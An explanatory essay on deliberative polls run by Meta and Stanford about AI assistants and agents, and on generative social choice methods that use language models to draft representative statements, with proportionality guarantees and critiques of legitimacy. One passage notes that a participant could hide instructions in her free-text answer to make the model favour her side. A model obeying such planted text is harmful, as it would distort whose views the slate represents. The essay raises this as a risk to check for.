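A year later, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents instead of chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes this 2024 forum, which took place in five countries, including India and Nigeria, and had a control group of 1,033. One of the forum's two guiding questions was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta wanted to hear from people beyond the Global North.

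Participants considered 19 proposals, and Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises their preferences. They preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory on by default or answer a single question about it at the start. They also liked reminders that an agent can personalise its behaviour. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell the user when they pick up on emotional cues. These preferences go further than those of 2023 because they concern when an assistant should ask, as well as whether it should. An assistant built on them would probably raise the question again with the woman who takes lithium when she first mentions a medicine.

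The summary reports what participants preferred, but not how much more their views changed than the control group's. Participants in these five countries may have held the same views before the discussion. Meta interpreted the results as support for personalised AI within limits, while Stanford's account emphasises control and consent more. Both interpretations fit the preferences, but a product team that read only Meta's account might conclude that people want more personalisation, when participants were mainly concerned with who makes decisions about it.

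### The industry-wide forum of 2025

At the industry-wide forum of November 2025, 503 participants from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined the forum. Participants were comfortable with agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action.

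In both countries, people preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted an agent to learn about a user's culture by asking, and Meta reports that they did not want it to draw conclusions from location or language. An agent planning a dinner for someone who writes in Hindi should therefore ask what the guests eat. Guessing from the language would insult some users and might lead the agent to choose the wrong food for others. This preference also helps explain why participants in 2023 could want both standard answers and personalisation, if they disliked an assistant drawing its own conclusions from their data.

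Neither Meta nor Stanford CDDRL gives before-and-after percentages or control-group results in its summary. The summaries report what participants thought at the end, but don't show that deliberation influenced their views. The Collective Intelligence Project's survey on agents had already found, without any discussion among participants, that around eight in ten people preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes matters. This agreement supports the conclusion but weakens the argument that a deliberative poll is needed to reach it. The two exercises were also not fully independent, because the organisers planned to use findings from the Project's surveys in the forum.

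Meta ran another forum with Stanford the same month, on AI glasses, with 319 Americans. The results suggest that people want different products to ask for consent in different ways. After discussion, 86 per cent wanted glasses to record only when the wearer tells them to, up from 73 per cent. Only 46 per cent supported glasses that decide what is worth recording and then interrupt to ask permission. A request before a bank transfer is welcome because transfers are rare and hard to undo, but glasses that ask all day would be a nuisance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares participants with the control group only before the event, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point rise came from the discussion.

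### Who paid and who set the questions

Meta paid for the 2023 forum and chose the four countries. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that says it designed and delivered the forum with Stanford, describes the event as "sponsored by Meta". An advisory committee vetted the briefings and provided many of the experts. Chang and colleagues do not say who wrote the briefings or who chose the proposals. This is a serious gap because the list of proposals determines the possible findings.

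Meta organised the 2024 forum and the one on AI glasses with Stanford. For the industry-wide forum, Stanford convened the companies, and the Collective Intelligence Project advised them. The Project also vetted the briefings, along with academics from two Indian institutions and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group. Some of these reviewers then sat on the expert panels. This made good use of their expertise, but anything they overlooked could have been missing from both the briefings and the panels. In its announcement of the forum, the lab promised companies better "product market fit" as well as trust and legitimacy, and did not say who would bear the costs.

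A poll on legislation can avoid some of these doubts. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado to deliberate on AI regulation, using proposals from a Colorado law. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, so the poll reveals little about people's views on chatbots. But anyone could compare the poll's agenda with the law's public text. A company could do something similar by taking proposals from its published rules for models, or by letting participants add their own.

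Publication is another safeguard. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), wrote that the company released the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit from them. Unlike the short summaries of the industry-wide forum, the full tables let outsiders do the subtraction themselves and notice, for example, that some of the German effects are doubtful.

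### Whether confident speakers win

People who have sat on committees will suspect that a discussion measures who talks best. A retired lawyer may persuade a group of eight that personalisation is harmless while a cleaner who knows what it is like to share a phone with her family says nothing, and the cleaner's second questionnaire would then record the lawyer's opinion.

The organisers' main defence is the software, which controls the speaking queue and prompts people who stay silent. In the forum on AI glasses, over 90 per cent of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part. This is good evidence that people could join the discussion, but much weaker evidence that they had equal influence on it, because a lawyer can still win the argument when a cleaner has the same speaking time.

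Comparisons between social groups are more informative, because if confident groups usually dominated the discussions, other groups should move towards their views. In Spain in 2023, men were initially 19 percentage points more likely than women to support letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, and the gap fell to 12 points because women moved towards the men's position. In Brazil, however, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 points to 14. In the United States, people who had used chatbots and people who had not generally moved towards each other, although the users might have been expected to dominate.

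The forum on AI glasses shows no consistent pattern either. Before discussion, people in cities, suburbs and the countryside differed significantly on ten proposals, and afterwards on only two. People with different levels of education differed significantly on one proposal before and seven afterwards. If graduates had persuaded everyone else, those differences would have shrunk. But only 4 per cent of participants, or about 14 people, had not finished high school, so the comparison by education is fragile. These figures are also averages over many small groups, so they could hide one group that followed a lawyer and another that followed a cleaner. A better test would check whether members of the same small group ended up with more similar views than people from different groups, and whether their views ended up closer to those of whoever had spoken most.

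### Whether the briefings steer opinion

The worry about briefings is harder to answer. Participants learn about an unfamiliar subject over a few days from materials the organisers provide, and they may absorb the organisers' outlook. In the forum on AI glasses, 20 per cent agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. This figure could be too low, since people may not notice effective steering, or too high, if they resented software that moved them on to the next proposal.

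People leave these events liking AI more, and this is the most suspicious pattern because a company that sells AI would be glad to pay for that result. In all ten of the lab's national samples from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact rose, by between 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, take it as established that deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI.

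People may have come to like AI more because they tried it, rather than because Meta steered them. The share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose from 60 to 71 per cent over the 2023 forum. Participants also became more critical on some points. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent, and the share of Germans who saw a privacy problem in what users tell chatbots rose from 59 to 69 per cent. Support for secret memory fell, which is hard to explain as steering in Meta's interest, because Meta depends on advertising and has reason to want more data. However, the figures on optimism and bias do not subtract the control group's change, so they cannot show how much the event itself contributed.

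Opinion on the same proposal also moved in opposite directions in different countries. Support for having chatbots present the perspectives of international organisations, even where these conflict with local views, fell from 70 to 62 per cent in Brazil and rose from 47 to 55 per cent in Spain. Both changes in the ratings were significant after subtracting the change in the control group. A briefing that pushed everyone towards one answer should not have produced opposite shifts. It could still have led everyone to treat the question as one about international and local sources, when some participants might have preferred a chatbot that stays out of such disputes.

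People did not absorb everything they read. Chang and colleagues note that the briefings contained the answers to all five knowledge questions, yet only half of the Americans knew what a hallucination was after the 2023 event. In the forum on AI glasses, the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose from 12 to 13 per cent. Such results reduce the concern that the written materials steered people's answers, but they also make it harder to call the final answers informed opinion.

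The control group received no briefing and had no discussion, so comparing it with the participants measures only the combined effect of the whole weekend. If a slanted video had caused all of the change and the small groups none, the table of effects would look the same. Organisers could separate the two effects by adding a group that reads the briefing without discussing it, and another that reads a briefing written by different people.

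## The case for a short set of statements with a guarantee of representation

The ratings from a deliberative poll can't reveal support for an option that nobody listed, and nothing ensures that the summary a company eventually reads gives each group of participants its fair share of space. Voting rules can guarantee fair representation. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, researchers prove what a rule will do for every possible set of ballots. They can prove, for instance, that a fifth of the voters can always secure one of five seats if they agree on a candidate. But researchers need a list of candidates in advance to prove such results.

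Fish and colleagues built their method on the contrast between voting and deliberation. In their view, voting works for any number of people and offers guarantees, but only when the options are fixed, while deliberation can handle open questions but is hard to scale and guarantees nothing about the outcome. A language model might combine the two, because it can write options that nobody foresaw and predict from a person's own words how she would rate them. They call this combination generative social choice.

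Nobody can prove theorems about what a language model will write, so Fish and colleagues divide the work into two steps. They first assume a model that answers two kinds of question perfectly, and prove what a process built on those answers guarantees. They then measure how close a real model comes. The proofs stay valid as models improve, which is useful because measurements in this field go out of date within a year. For any actual slate of statements, though, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model's answers are.

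### Two questions for a language model

Suppose n people have written down what they think about assistants that remember health details, and the organisers want a slate of k statements. The candidates are all the sensible statements anyone could make, far too many to list. Each person i would give each possible statement α a rating, written u_i(α), for how well it captures her view. Fish and colleagues used a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The organisers know few, if any, of these ratings, so they have to rely on the model's estimates.

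The model answers two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, it predicts how person i would rate statement α, and in a generative query, it writes a statement for a group, given a number r. The ideal answer to a generative query is the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. For a group of six and r = 3, the model should find a statement that three members would rate highly, whatever the other three think. With r = 6, it should make the lowest rating in the group as high as possible, and with r = 1, it can write for a single member.

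Fish and colleagues treat each statement as a whole viewpoint and want every person to have one statement that captures her view well. Counting a person as represented if she mildly agreed with most of the slate would have rewarded vague, inoffensive statements, like some of the winners in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 survey.

### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation, or BJR. A slate satisfies it if the organisers can assign each person i to one statement on the slate, written ω(i), so that every statement gets an equal number of people (n/k, rounded up or down) and there is no group S, statement α and rating level θ for which all of the following hold:

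1. S contains at least n/k people.
2. Everyone in S would rate α at θ or higher.
3. Everyone in S rates her assigned statement ω(i) below θ.

There are n/k people per statement, so a group of that size deserves a statement. If its members would all rate the same statement 5 or higher, whether or not it is on the slate, then at least one of them must be assigned a statement she rates 5 or higher.

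The condition requires only that at least one member of each large enough group be satisfied, but it applies to every possible group at once. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people have a claim. If 40 people would all rate a certain statement 6, and 20 of them were assigned statements they rate below 6, those 20 would be a group with no satisfied member, which breaks the rule. So at least 21 of the 40 must have a statement they rate 6. Up to 19 people who agree perfectly may still get statements they dislike, and if only 15 people hold a view, they have no claim at all. The organisers therefore decide which minorities are protected when they choose the number of statements. With ten statements instead of five, any 10 people would have a claim.

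The word "balanced" matters because an older condition, ordinary justified representation, can leave a majority under-represented. For example, two of three people might want assistants to remember their medication, while the third wants assistants to store nothing. A slate with one statement in favour of remembering and two in favour of storing nothing passes the older condition, which lets any number of people share a statement, because everybody can find one she likes. Yet the two-thirds who want memory get only a third of the slate. With three people and three statements, BJR requires each statement to go to exactly one person, so one of the two who want memory is assigned "store nothing", which she rates 0. One person is a large enough group to object here, and the slate fails BJR because she would rate another statement on offer higher.

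The balance requirement matters a lot to anyone who reads the slate as a picture of opinion. Fish and colleagues later gave an example in which nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite. Without the requirement, a slate with one statement for each side would pass, and a product manager who read it would think the public was evenly divided.

Some older conditions also catch the three-person case, by adding up each person's ratings of every statement on the slate. Fish and colleagues reject them because of how they handle other cases. Suppose two people need two statements. Each has a precise statement that she would rate 3 and the other would rate 0, and both would rate two vaguer statements 2. Adding up the ratings favours the vague pair, which is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to each person, over the precise pair, which is worth 3 + 0 = 3. BJR accepts only the precise pair, which suits somebody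 who wants to know what people think, but a company looking for a rule that both people would accept might sensibly prefer the vague pair.

Several older conditions would reject some slates that BJR passes, so BJR is not simply the strictest condition available. Fish and colleagues describe a case with six people and four statements, in which three of the people all like the same two statements. Those three are half the population, so they deserve half the slate. BJR still passes a slate on which only one statement appeals to any of them, because the assignment leaves just one person unhappy and a group needs at least two people.

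A stricter version of BJR would forbid any slate that a large enough group would unanimously like to improve on, even if its members' ratings don't all cross the same level θ. Fish and colleagues prove that sometimes no slate can satisfy this version. In their example, three people have preferences that run in a circle, three others have a similar circle over different statements, and the slate has room for three statements. One of the circles gets at most one statement, and whichever it is, two people in that circle would both prefer the same alternative. BJR itself can always be satisfied because it requires a common level. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that BJR does not explicitly reward a slate for variety and proposes a version that does.

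### Six people and two statements

Fish and colleagues' basic procedure, Process 1, builds the slate one statement at a time. In this invented case, six people need two statements about health memory, so each statement has to serve three people. The table shows how each person would rate four statements. A real model would search all possible statements, not just these four.

| | Store nothing medical | Ask every time | Keep it unless the user deletes it | Respect privacy |
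|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Elif | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Frank | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

In the first round, the process finds the statement with the highest third-best rating among all six people. The top three ratings for "Store nothing medical" are 6, 5 and 5, so its third-best is 5. The third-best rating for every other statement is 4. "Store nothing medical" therefore goes on the slate, and the process assigns it to Ana, Ben and Carla, the three people who like it most, and sets them aside.

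In the second round only Dev, Elif and Frank are left, so the third-best rating for each statement is also the lowest. It is 0 for "store nothing medical", 2 for "ask every time", 4 for "keep it unless the user deletes it" and 3 for "respect privacy". The process picks "keep it unless the user deletes it" and stops, because everyone now has a statement they rate 4 or higher. It does not pick "respect privacy", which everyone finds acceptable but not accurate.

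The proof that this always produces BJR is short. If three people would all give some statement at least a 5, all three are still waiting at the start of the round in which the process first sets one of them aside. Their statement is therefore available, and its third-highest rating is at least 5. The model returns the best statement it can, so that statement's third-highest rating is also at least 5. The process then assigns it to the three people who rated it highest, all of whom must have rated it 5 or more. At least one of them is from the original group and now has a statement at the level the group could have agreed on, so the group has no complaint. The argument works for any number of people and statements, and it covers every statement anyone could write, which no vote on a fixed list can do.

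The process also takes little computation. With 100 people and five statements, it needs five generative queries and at most 300 predictions, because it compares 100 people in the first round, 80 in the second, and so on down to 20.

But the slate leaves out "Ask every time", which has the highest average rating in the table, 3.8, against 2.8 and 3.0 for the two statements that won. A company that has to choose a single default for everybody would probably want to know about it. From the slate, the company would learn that people divide into two equal camps, which is true and useful, but not that there was a compromise between them.

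### When the model cannot read everybody

Process 1 needs a model that can read everything the participants wrote at once. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and Fish and colleagues prove that this limit is a real obstacle.

In the earlier example of 100 people and five statements, suppose that the model can write for at most 16 people at once. Suppose also that all 100 people like one popular statement and that, for every possible set of 16 people, there is a narrow statement that only those 16 like. For any 16 people, the narrow statement is as good as the popular one, so the model may return a narrow one every time, however often it is asked. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people. The other 20 are enough for a claim, but they like nothing on the slate, even though they would all have liked the popular statement.

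If the model can write for 20 people at once, the organisers could in principle try every group of 20, but a population of 100 contains about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. Even if the model can read an eighth of the population at a time, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the population. Fish and colleagues' lower bound is (2/k)·e^(n/12k), which is more than 10³⁵ queries for n = 10,000 people and k = 10 statements.

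These results depend on very strange opinions, however. Among real people, not every combination of 16 has a statement that only those 16 like. Fish and colleagues measure the complexity of opinions using the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory. It is the size d of the largest set of people in which every subset has a statement that appeals to all its members and to nobody else in the set. A high d would mean, for example, that people who want assistants to remember everything and people who want them to remember nothing often like a statement that everyone in between rejects. If opinions differ along only three dimensions, and people like a statement more the closer it is to their own position, d is 4.

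As long as d is finite, a random sample is enough. In Process 2, the organisers draw a new sample for each round, ask the model to write a statement for the people in it who don't have one yet, and then predict everybody's rating of that statement one person at a time. With high probability, the slate satisfies BJR. The required sample size grows in proportion to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the accepted risk of failure, and doesn't depend on the size of the population.

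That is an elegant answer to the worry about scale, but it is not yet practical. For five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, and this number must still be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. GPT-4o, which Fish and colleagues used, can process 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly ten per person. Their sample had 100 people, so they could give the model everyone's views in summary and use Process 1.

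### How well a real model predicts ratings

To test the predictions, Fish and colleagues used a survey about abortion policy that 100 American residents completed in August 2024. Participants answered open questions, which took a median of 26 minutes, and rated five example statements. The researchers then hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from everything else the person had written and rated, for a total of 500 predictions. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the average error is 0.93 on the seven-point scale, slightly less than the step from "very well" to "excellently".

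Process 1 uses only the order of the ratings, so the more relevant test is how often the model correctly predicts which of two ratings is higher. When the two real ratings differed, it was right 86.7 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It also did well when both ratings were of the same statement (83.3 per cent) or came from the same person (87.4 per cent). It had therefore learned something about how particular people react to particular statements, not just which statements are popular or which people give everything high marks.

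The 83.3 per cent accuracy is the main concern, because each round ends by choosing the people who like a given statement most, and the model puts two people in the wrong order about one time in six. Most of these mistakes are between neighbouring ratings and do little harm, since someone who rates a statement 5 is assigned it in place of someone who rates it 6.

Abortion is probably an easy subject for this kind of prediction. Most Americans have had an opinion on it for years, and a few sentences reveal a lot about what else they think. Opinions about chatbot memory are newer and less connected. A person who doesn't want an assistant to remember her medication may or may not mind it remembering her children's names, and a model probably couldn't tell from a paragraph about medicine. The predictions also used four ratings from the same person, which many surveys don't collect.

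### Why the model writes several candidates

Writing statements was harder than predicting. Fish and colleagues first tried to get each statement from a single request, but the results didn't sufficiently reflect how many people the statement was meant to satisfy. When they split the task into two steps, the model was poor at picking out people who might agree, but good at writing a statement for a group it was given.

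So the researchers used a conventional program for the first step. GPT-4o summarises what each person wrote as a list of points, and the researchers draw 50 points at random from all the lists. The model rates how far each person agrees with each of the 50 points. The program treats these ratings as coordinates and finds people who are close to one another. The model then reads the summaries of one such group, notes where its members agree and disagree, and drafts a statement in the first person.

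The program can pick a bad group, and the model can write a bad draft, so every round produces several candidate statements. In the abortion study, the program split the remaining people into equal clusters, five in the first round and one in the last. It also added two groups of five neighbours and two groups of ten. Small groups tend to agree more closely, so their statements can be more specific. Unused drafts from earlier rounds remained candidates. The model predicted how each remaining person would rate each candidate, and the one with the best score went on the slate.

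Comparing candidates seems to help. In one test, Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared the model's statements with the four the participants had written, judging each statement by its lowest rating in the group. A single statement from the model beat all four human ones 61 per cent of the time, whereas a writer only as good as the participants would have done so 20 per cent of the time. The best of four attempts won 79 per cent of the time, but the gain is smaller than it looks because such a writer would win half the time with four attempts. A second test was closer to the real task. The process had to find a statement that 20 of 80 people would rate very highly. One attempt was enough in about half of the 50 trials but sometimes went badly wrong, while four attempts almost always succeeded.

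In both tests, the participants never saw the new statements, so the ratings are the model's predictions. The tests probably overstate how well the method works, because choosing the best of four candidates by predicted rating tends to select one whose predicted rating is too high. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use predictions in place of real ratings, which is why they also showed their finished slates to new groups of people.

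### A word limit and room for error

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by replacing the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If 100 people share 100 words, each person is in effect entitled to one word, so a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. This largely solves the problem of small minorities. Fifteen people who agree with one another are too few to be guaranteed one of five statements, but under the word limit they are entitled to a statement of 15 words.

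The new process starts with the highest rating level and prompts the model for a statement of a given length that as many people as possible would rate that highly. If the statement has enough supporters to justify its length, the process adds it and sets those supporters aside. If not, it tries other lengths, and then a lower rating level.

Fish and colleagues' extension also allows for four kinds of error in the model's answers. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β points. A statement may attract only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have had, and those supporters may like it up to δ points less than requested. The model may also search only among statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length, an allowance they included because GPT-4o often stayed well under the limit. These errors weaken the guarantee by a known amount. A group has to be 1/(γμ) times as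 large as before to have a claim, and its members can complain only if their assigned statements all fall more than 2β + δ points short of the level they could have agreed on.

With β = 1, δ = 0 and γ = μ = 0.8, for example, a group must be about 1.6 times the normal size and the shortfall must exceed two points. Prediction errors count double because the model may underrate how much a group would like a good statement, and then overrate how much one of its members likes the statement she gets instead. Fish and colleagues also prove that no other process using such a model could do better on ratings, or much better on group size.

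In this formula, β is the largest error that ever occurs, so the measured error of 0.93, which is an average, can't be used for it. If the worst predictions miss by three points, 2β is six, the full width of a scale from 0 to 6, and the guarantee rules nothing out. In simulations with artificial people and random errors, the process did far better than this worst case. For the models people have tested, these simulations, rather than the theorem, are good reason to expect decent slates despite the models' flaws.

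Fish and colleagues tested the method on real text with PROSE, a program that needs only some text from each person. They used three sets of 80 drug reviews each, and comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky. Slates were limited to 160 words for the reviews and 164 for the comments, which is two words per reviewer and four per resident. They compared PROSE with four simpler methods, including asking GPT-4o for a proportional set of opinions. On a scale from 1 to 6, PROSE's slates had average ratings between 3.4 and 3.9, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for the other methods. PROSE came first on all four sets, although on one set its lead over two of the other methods could have been due to chance.

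Fish and colleagues also took 100 statements that PROSE had considered for each set and checked how many of them revealed a violation of the word-limit version of BJR. Between 5 and 19 per cent did, compared with 13 to 68 per cent for the simpler methods. One of the simpler methods, PROSE with five statements and no word limit, produced slates two to three times as long but still did worse, partly because five viewpoints didn't cover everybody.

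GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, supplied all of these ratings; no reviewer or resident did. A quicker version of the same model made the predictions inside PROSE. Fish and colleagues note that the two versions agreed only weakly, which makes it less likely that PROSE was in effect being tested against its own predictions. It also means that at least one version was often wrong about what people think, and it is not known which.

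PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes per slate, which is fine for a report but too slow when a user is waiting for an answer. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, look for a similar guarantee that is fast enough for conversation. When a user asks something contentious, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service, the assistant would consult perhaps ten simulated people out of a thousand, selected so that their answers proportionally represent the whole population. The method avoids writing statements for groups, which takes too many calls to the model. The theorems cover the human population if the simulations are faithful to the people they stand for, but the experiments only check whether the ten represent the thousand simulated people.

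### One statement instead of several

A slate suits a company that wants to understand its public, but a company that has to set a default needs one answer. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) tries to give a guarantee for a single answer. It starts from the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements a discussion group might agree on and picks the winner by vote. The paper objects that the voting rule lets a slim majority override everyone else, and proposes giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 30 per cent of the people can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70 per cent of the possible statements to it.

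For health memory, such a rule would probably choose "ask every time" over both "store nothing medical" and "keep it unless the user deletes it". The method also requires less of the model, which only has to produce typical statements at random. Chooi and colleagues call the generative queries behind a slate "much more complex and much harder to implement". Blair and Larson (2025) go further in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, building fairness between the participants into the choice of each word.

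A single statement hides disagreement. A reader who sees "ask every time" can't tell whether everyone wanted it or two hostile camps merely tolerated it, whereas a slate shows the camps. A company would do well to ask for both, using the slate to learn how opinion divides and the common-ground statement as a candidate for the default.

Chooi and colleagues' experiments also show that a model can write statements that represent a one-sided group poorly. They had GPT-5 mini play voters with invented biographies, and scored statements by how easily a group could veto them, with 0 as the ideal. In a mixed electorate, statements on abortion that a GPT model wrote after reading 20 opinions scored 0.006. With only conservative voters, the score was 0.23, worse than the 0.18 for a statement picked at random. A voting rule that chose among the opinions already submitted scored 0.001. Chooi and colleagues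 had expected the model to do worse with a one-sided group, because developers train models to suit the general population, which such a group doesn't resemble.

In the later rounds of Process 1, the model must write for whoever is left, who may well be a one-sided group. The slate from the real abortion study included a clearly anti-abortion statement, so the model can write for such groups, at least when it has detailed summaries of their views. The model also did better in the simulation once it had descriptions of the voters.

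### Checking the slate with a vote

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that organisers "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the slate that the process produced and on the statements they had written. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation of BJR. If one did, they could run the process again or assemble a slate from the statements people had voted on. The result would then be no worse than that of an ordinary vote, however badly the model had performed.

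This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, because it checks the guarantee against people's own ratings rather than the model's predictions. With 100 participants, each would have to rate about a hundred statements by other people for a complete check, so organisers would probably use only a selection. The check also covers only statements that participants wrote, so it would miss a violation that could be exposed only by a compromise nobody thought of.

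The risk of sabotage is another reason to hold a vote. A participant could hide instructions in her free-text answer telling the model to favour her side, and Fish and colleagues say they have not yet protected the process against this. A vote would expose a slate that ignored a fifth of the participants, though it would be much less likely to expose one that gave every group a statement but made one side's case a little more weakly than its supporters would have.

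## The case that consultation does not confer legitimacy

A vote can show whether a slate of statements represents the people who took part. Sceptics argue that even a perfectly representative slate would not give a company the right to impose any of those statements on the public. They are concerned with normative legitimacy, which means having the right to impose a rule, whatever people believe. For example, the manager of a block of flats might have no right to ban bicycles from the hallway even if her tenants think she does. Some sceptics want participants to have far more power, while others doubt that the public needs to take part at all.

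### Whether a company needs permission

Consultation can't make AI companies' design choices legitimate if those choices never needed a mandate, just as a bakery doesn't need one to put less salt in its bread. Himmelreich (2022) comes close to this view in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. He argues that the call for broad public participation in governing AI rests on weak grounds because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimation. He also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions and consumes resources in ways that lead to injustice. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic. Under that approach, an agency that answers to a parliament might rule on health memory, and a company's survey would add little.

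The comparison with a bakery gets weaker as a product affects more people who never bought it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the moral case for handing a decision to the public is stronger when it affects third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort and expense of asking. By that test, whether an assistant remembers that a woman takes lithium is mostly her own business. The default that her teenage nephew never changes is less of a private matter, and the socialist's neighbours have no setting to change. One of the paper's examples is a major change to models on which many people have come to depend emotionally, which would include altering what an AI companion remembers.

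So some decisions about personalisation do call for justification, and the sceptics' other arguments concern whether consultation can supply it.

### Agreeing is not authorising

Suppose the woman who takes lithium reads the statement "assistants should ask every time before storing anything medical" and replies that it captures her view perfectly. She has reported an opinion without authorizing anyone to make it a rule. She could consistently object if a company did so, perhaps because she thinks Congress should decide. Similarly, a tenant may want the hallway clear of bicycles and still deny that the manager has the authority to ban them.

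The argument is that a right to decide for other people must come from those people, through their consent or a procedure in which they have an equal say, and that rating a statement is neither. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* supports the first premise. It argues that the value of democracy lies in a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding issues of public concern, and concludes that giving more people access to AI realises democratic ideals only in part. By the same reasoning, a company that gives people the default they want has still made the choice by itself, even though the choice is popular.

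Defenders of consultation can accept the second premise and dispute the first. Many philosophers think power can also become legitimate through public justification, which means giving people reasons for a rule that they could accept. If they are right, the company can act without the woman's permission as long as it can justify its rule to her, and her answers help it find such a rule. This is a good reply, but it would require the company to publish its reasons and respond to objections as well as collect ratings.

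Organisers could reduce the gap by asking participants directly whether the company should adopt a statement as its default, and whether the company is the right body to decide. A yes to both would be much closer to authorisation than a high rating, but it would come only from the people in the sample.

### Who chooses the question

A company that consults the public usually decides what to ask, whom to ask, when to ask and which answers to offer. It might ask a thousand people whether an assistant's memory should be on or off by default, a month after its engineers finished building the memory. It can do this without asking whether advertising should fund the assistant, though advertising would give the company a reason to have the assistant remember as much as possible. The public can then change the default, but the company still makes the more important decision about funding. OpenAI's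 2023 grant programme covered only the behaviour of models, which excluded questions about the company's business or the pace of its research.

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes much of the new software for participation as an "engineers' democracy" that offers people better surveys. He collaborates with Fishkin, but objects that participants in deliberative polls cannot write proposals together. Reber helps direct a project that designs other forms of participation, so he has an alternative to promote, and he concedes that joint writing is much harder. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann argues more broadly, in a piece for Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, that technology companies keep control over the direction and purpose of AI, and that many people excuse this because only the companies seem to have the knowledge,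 money and speed to beat undemocratic rivals.

Defenders can fairly point out that somebody has to set the agenda in any process, and that governments set most of it in parliaments too. But a member of parliament can propose an amendment or vote against the timetable, which someone filling in a questionnaire can't do. Ovadya and colleagues describe an imaginary British citizens' assembly in which 100 people, chosen by lot, deliberate for 60 hours about AI and persuasion. They acknowledge that even there, representation is limited because the organisers define the topic first.

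Some exercises give participants some power over what is put to a vote. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project accepted statements from participants but excluded one that rejected AI altogether, because it thought nobody could act on it. A company could in principle act on such a statement by not building something. If the people a company consulted one year chose a question for the next year's consultation, such views would at least reach a vote.

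This objection defeats any claim that the public has approved a company's general direction. It is much weaker against a claim that the public has approved one particular default, provided the organisers asked about it clearly and early enough for the answers to change it.

### No power to compel, appeal or dismiss

Participants in a company's consultation can't force it to act on their views, appeal if it refuses, or dismiss the people responsible, whereas citizens who dislike a law can go to court or vote against the government that passed it.

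The classic source for this objection is Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, which draws its examples from three American federal programmes: urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities. Arnstein defined citizen participation as citizen power, and above all as a redistribution of power to people whom politics and the economy had excluded. She then ranked eight forms of it, from the top down:

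| Rung | Form | Arnstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Citizen control | Citizen power |
| 7 | Delegated power | Citizen power |
| 6 | Partnership | Citizen power |
| 5 | Placation | Tokenism |
| 4 | Consultation | Tokenism |
| 3 | Informing | Tokenism |
| 2 | Therapy | Nonparticipation |
| 1 | Manipulation | Nonparticipation |

Arnstein lists attitude surveys as a method of consultation, so a survey of what people want from chatbots belongs on the fourth rung. So does a deliberative poll or a slate, if the company only promises to read it. People on that rung may speak and be heard, but they cannot make anyone act on what they say. A permanent advisory council would reach only the fifth rung as long as the company keeps what Arnstein called the right to decide. She thought consultation could be a legitimate step towards full participation, but called it a "sham" if the people in charge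 offered nothing more.

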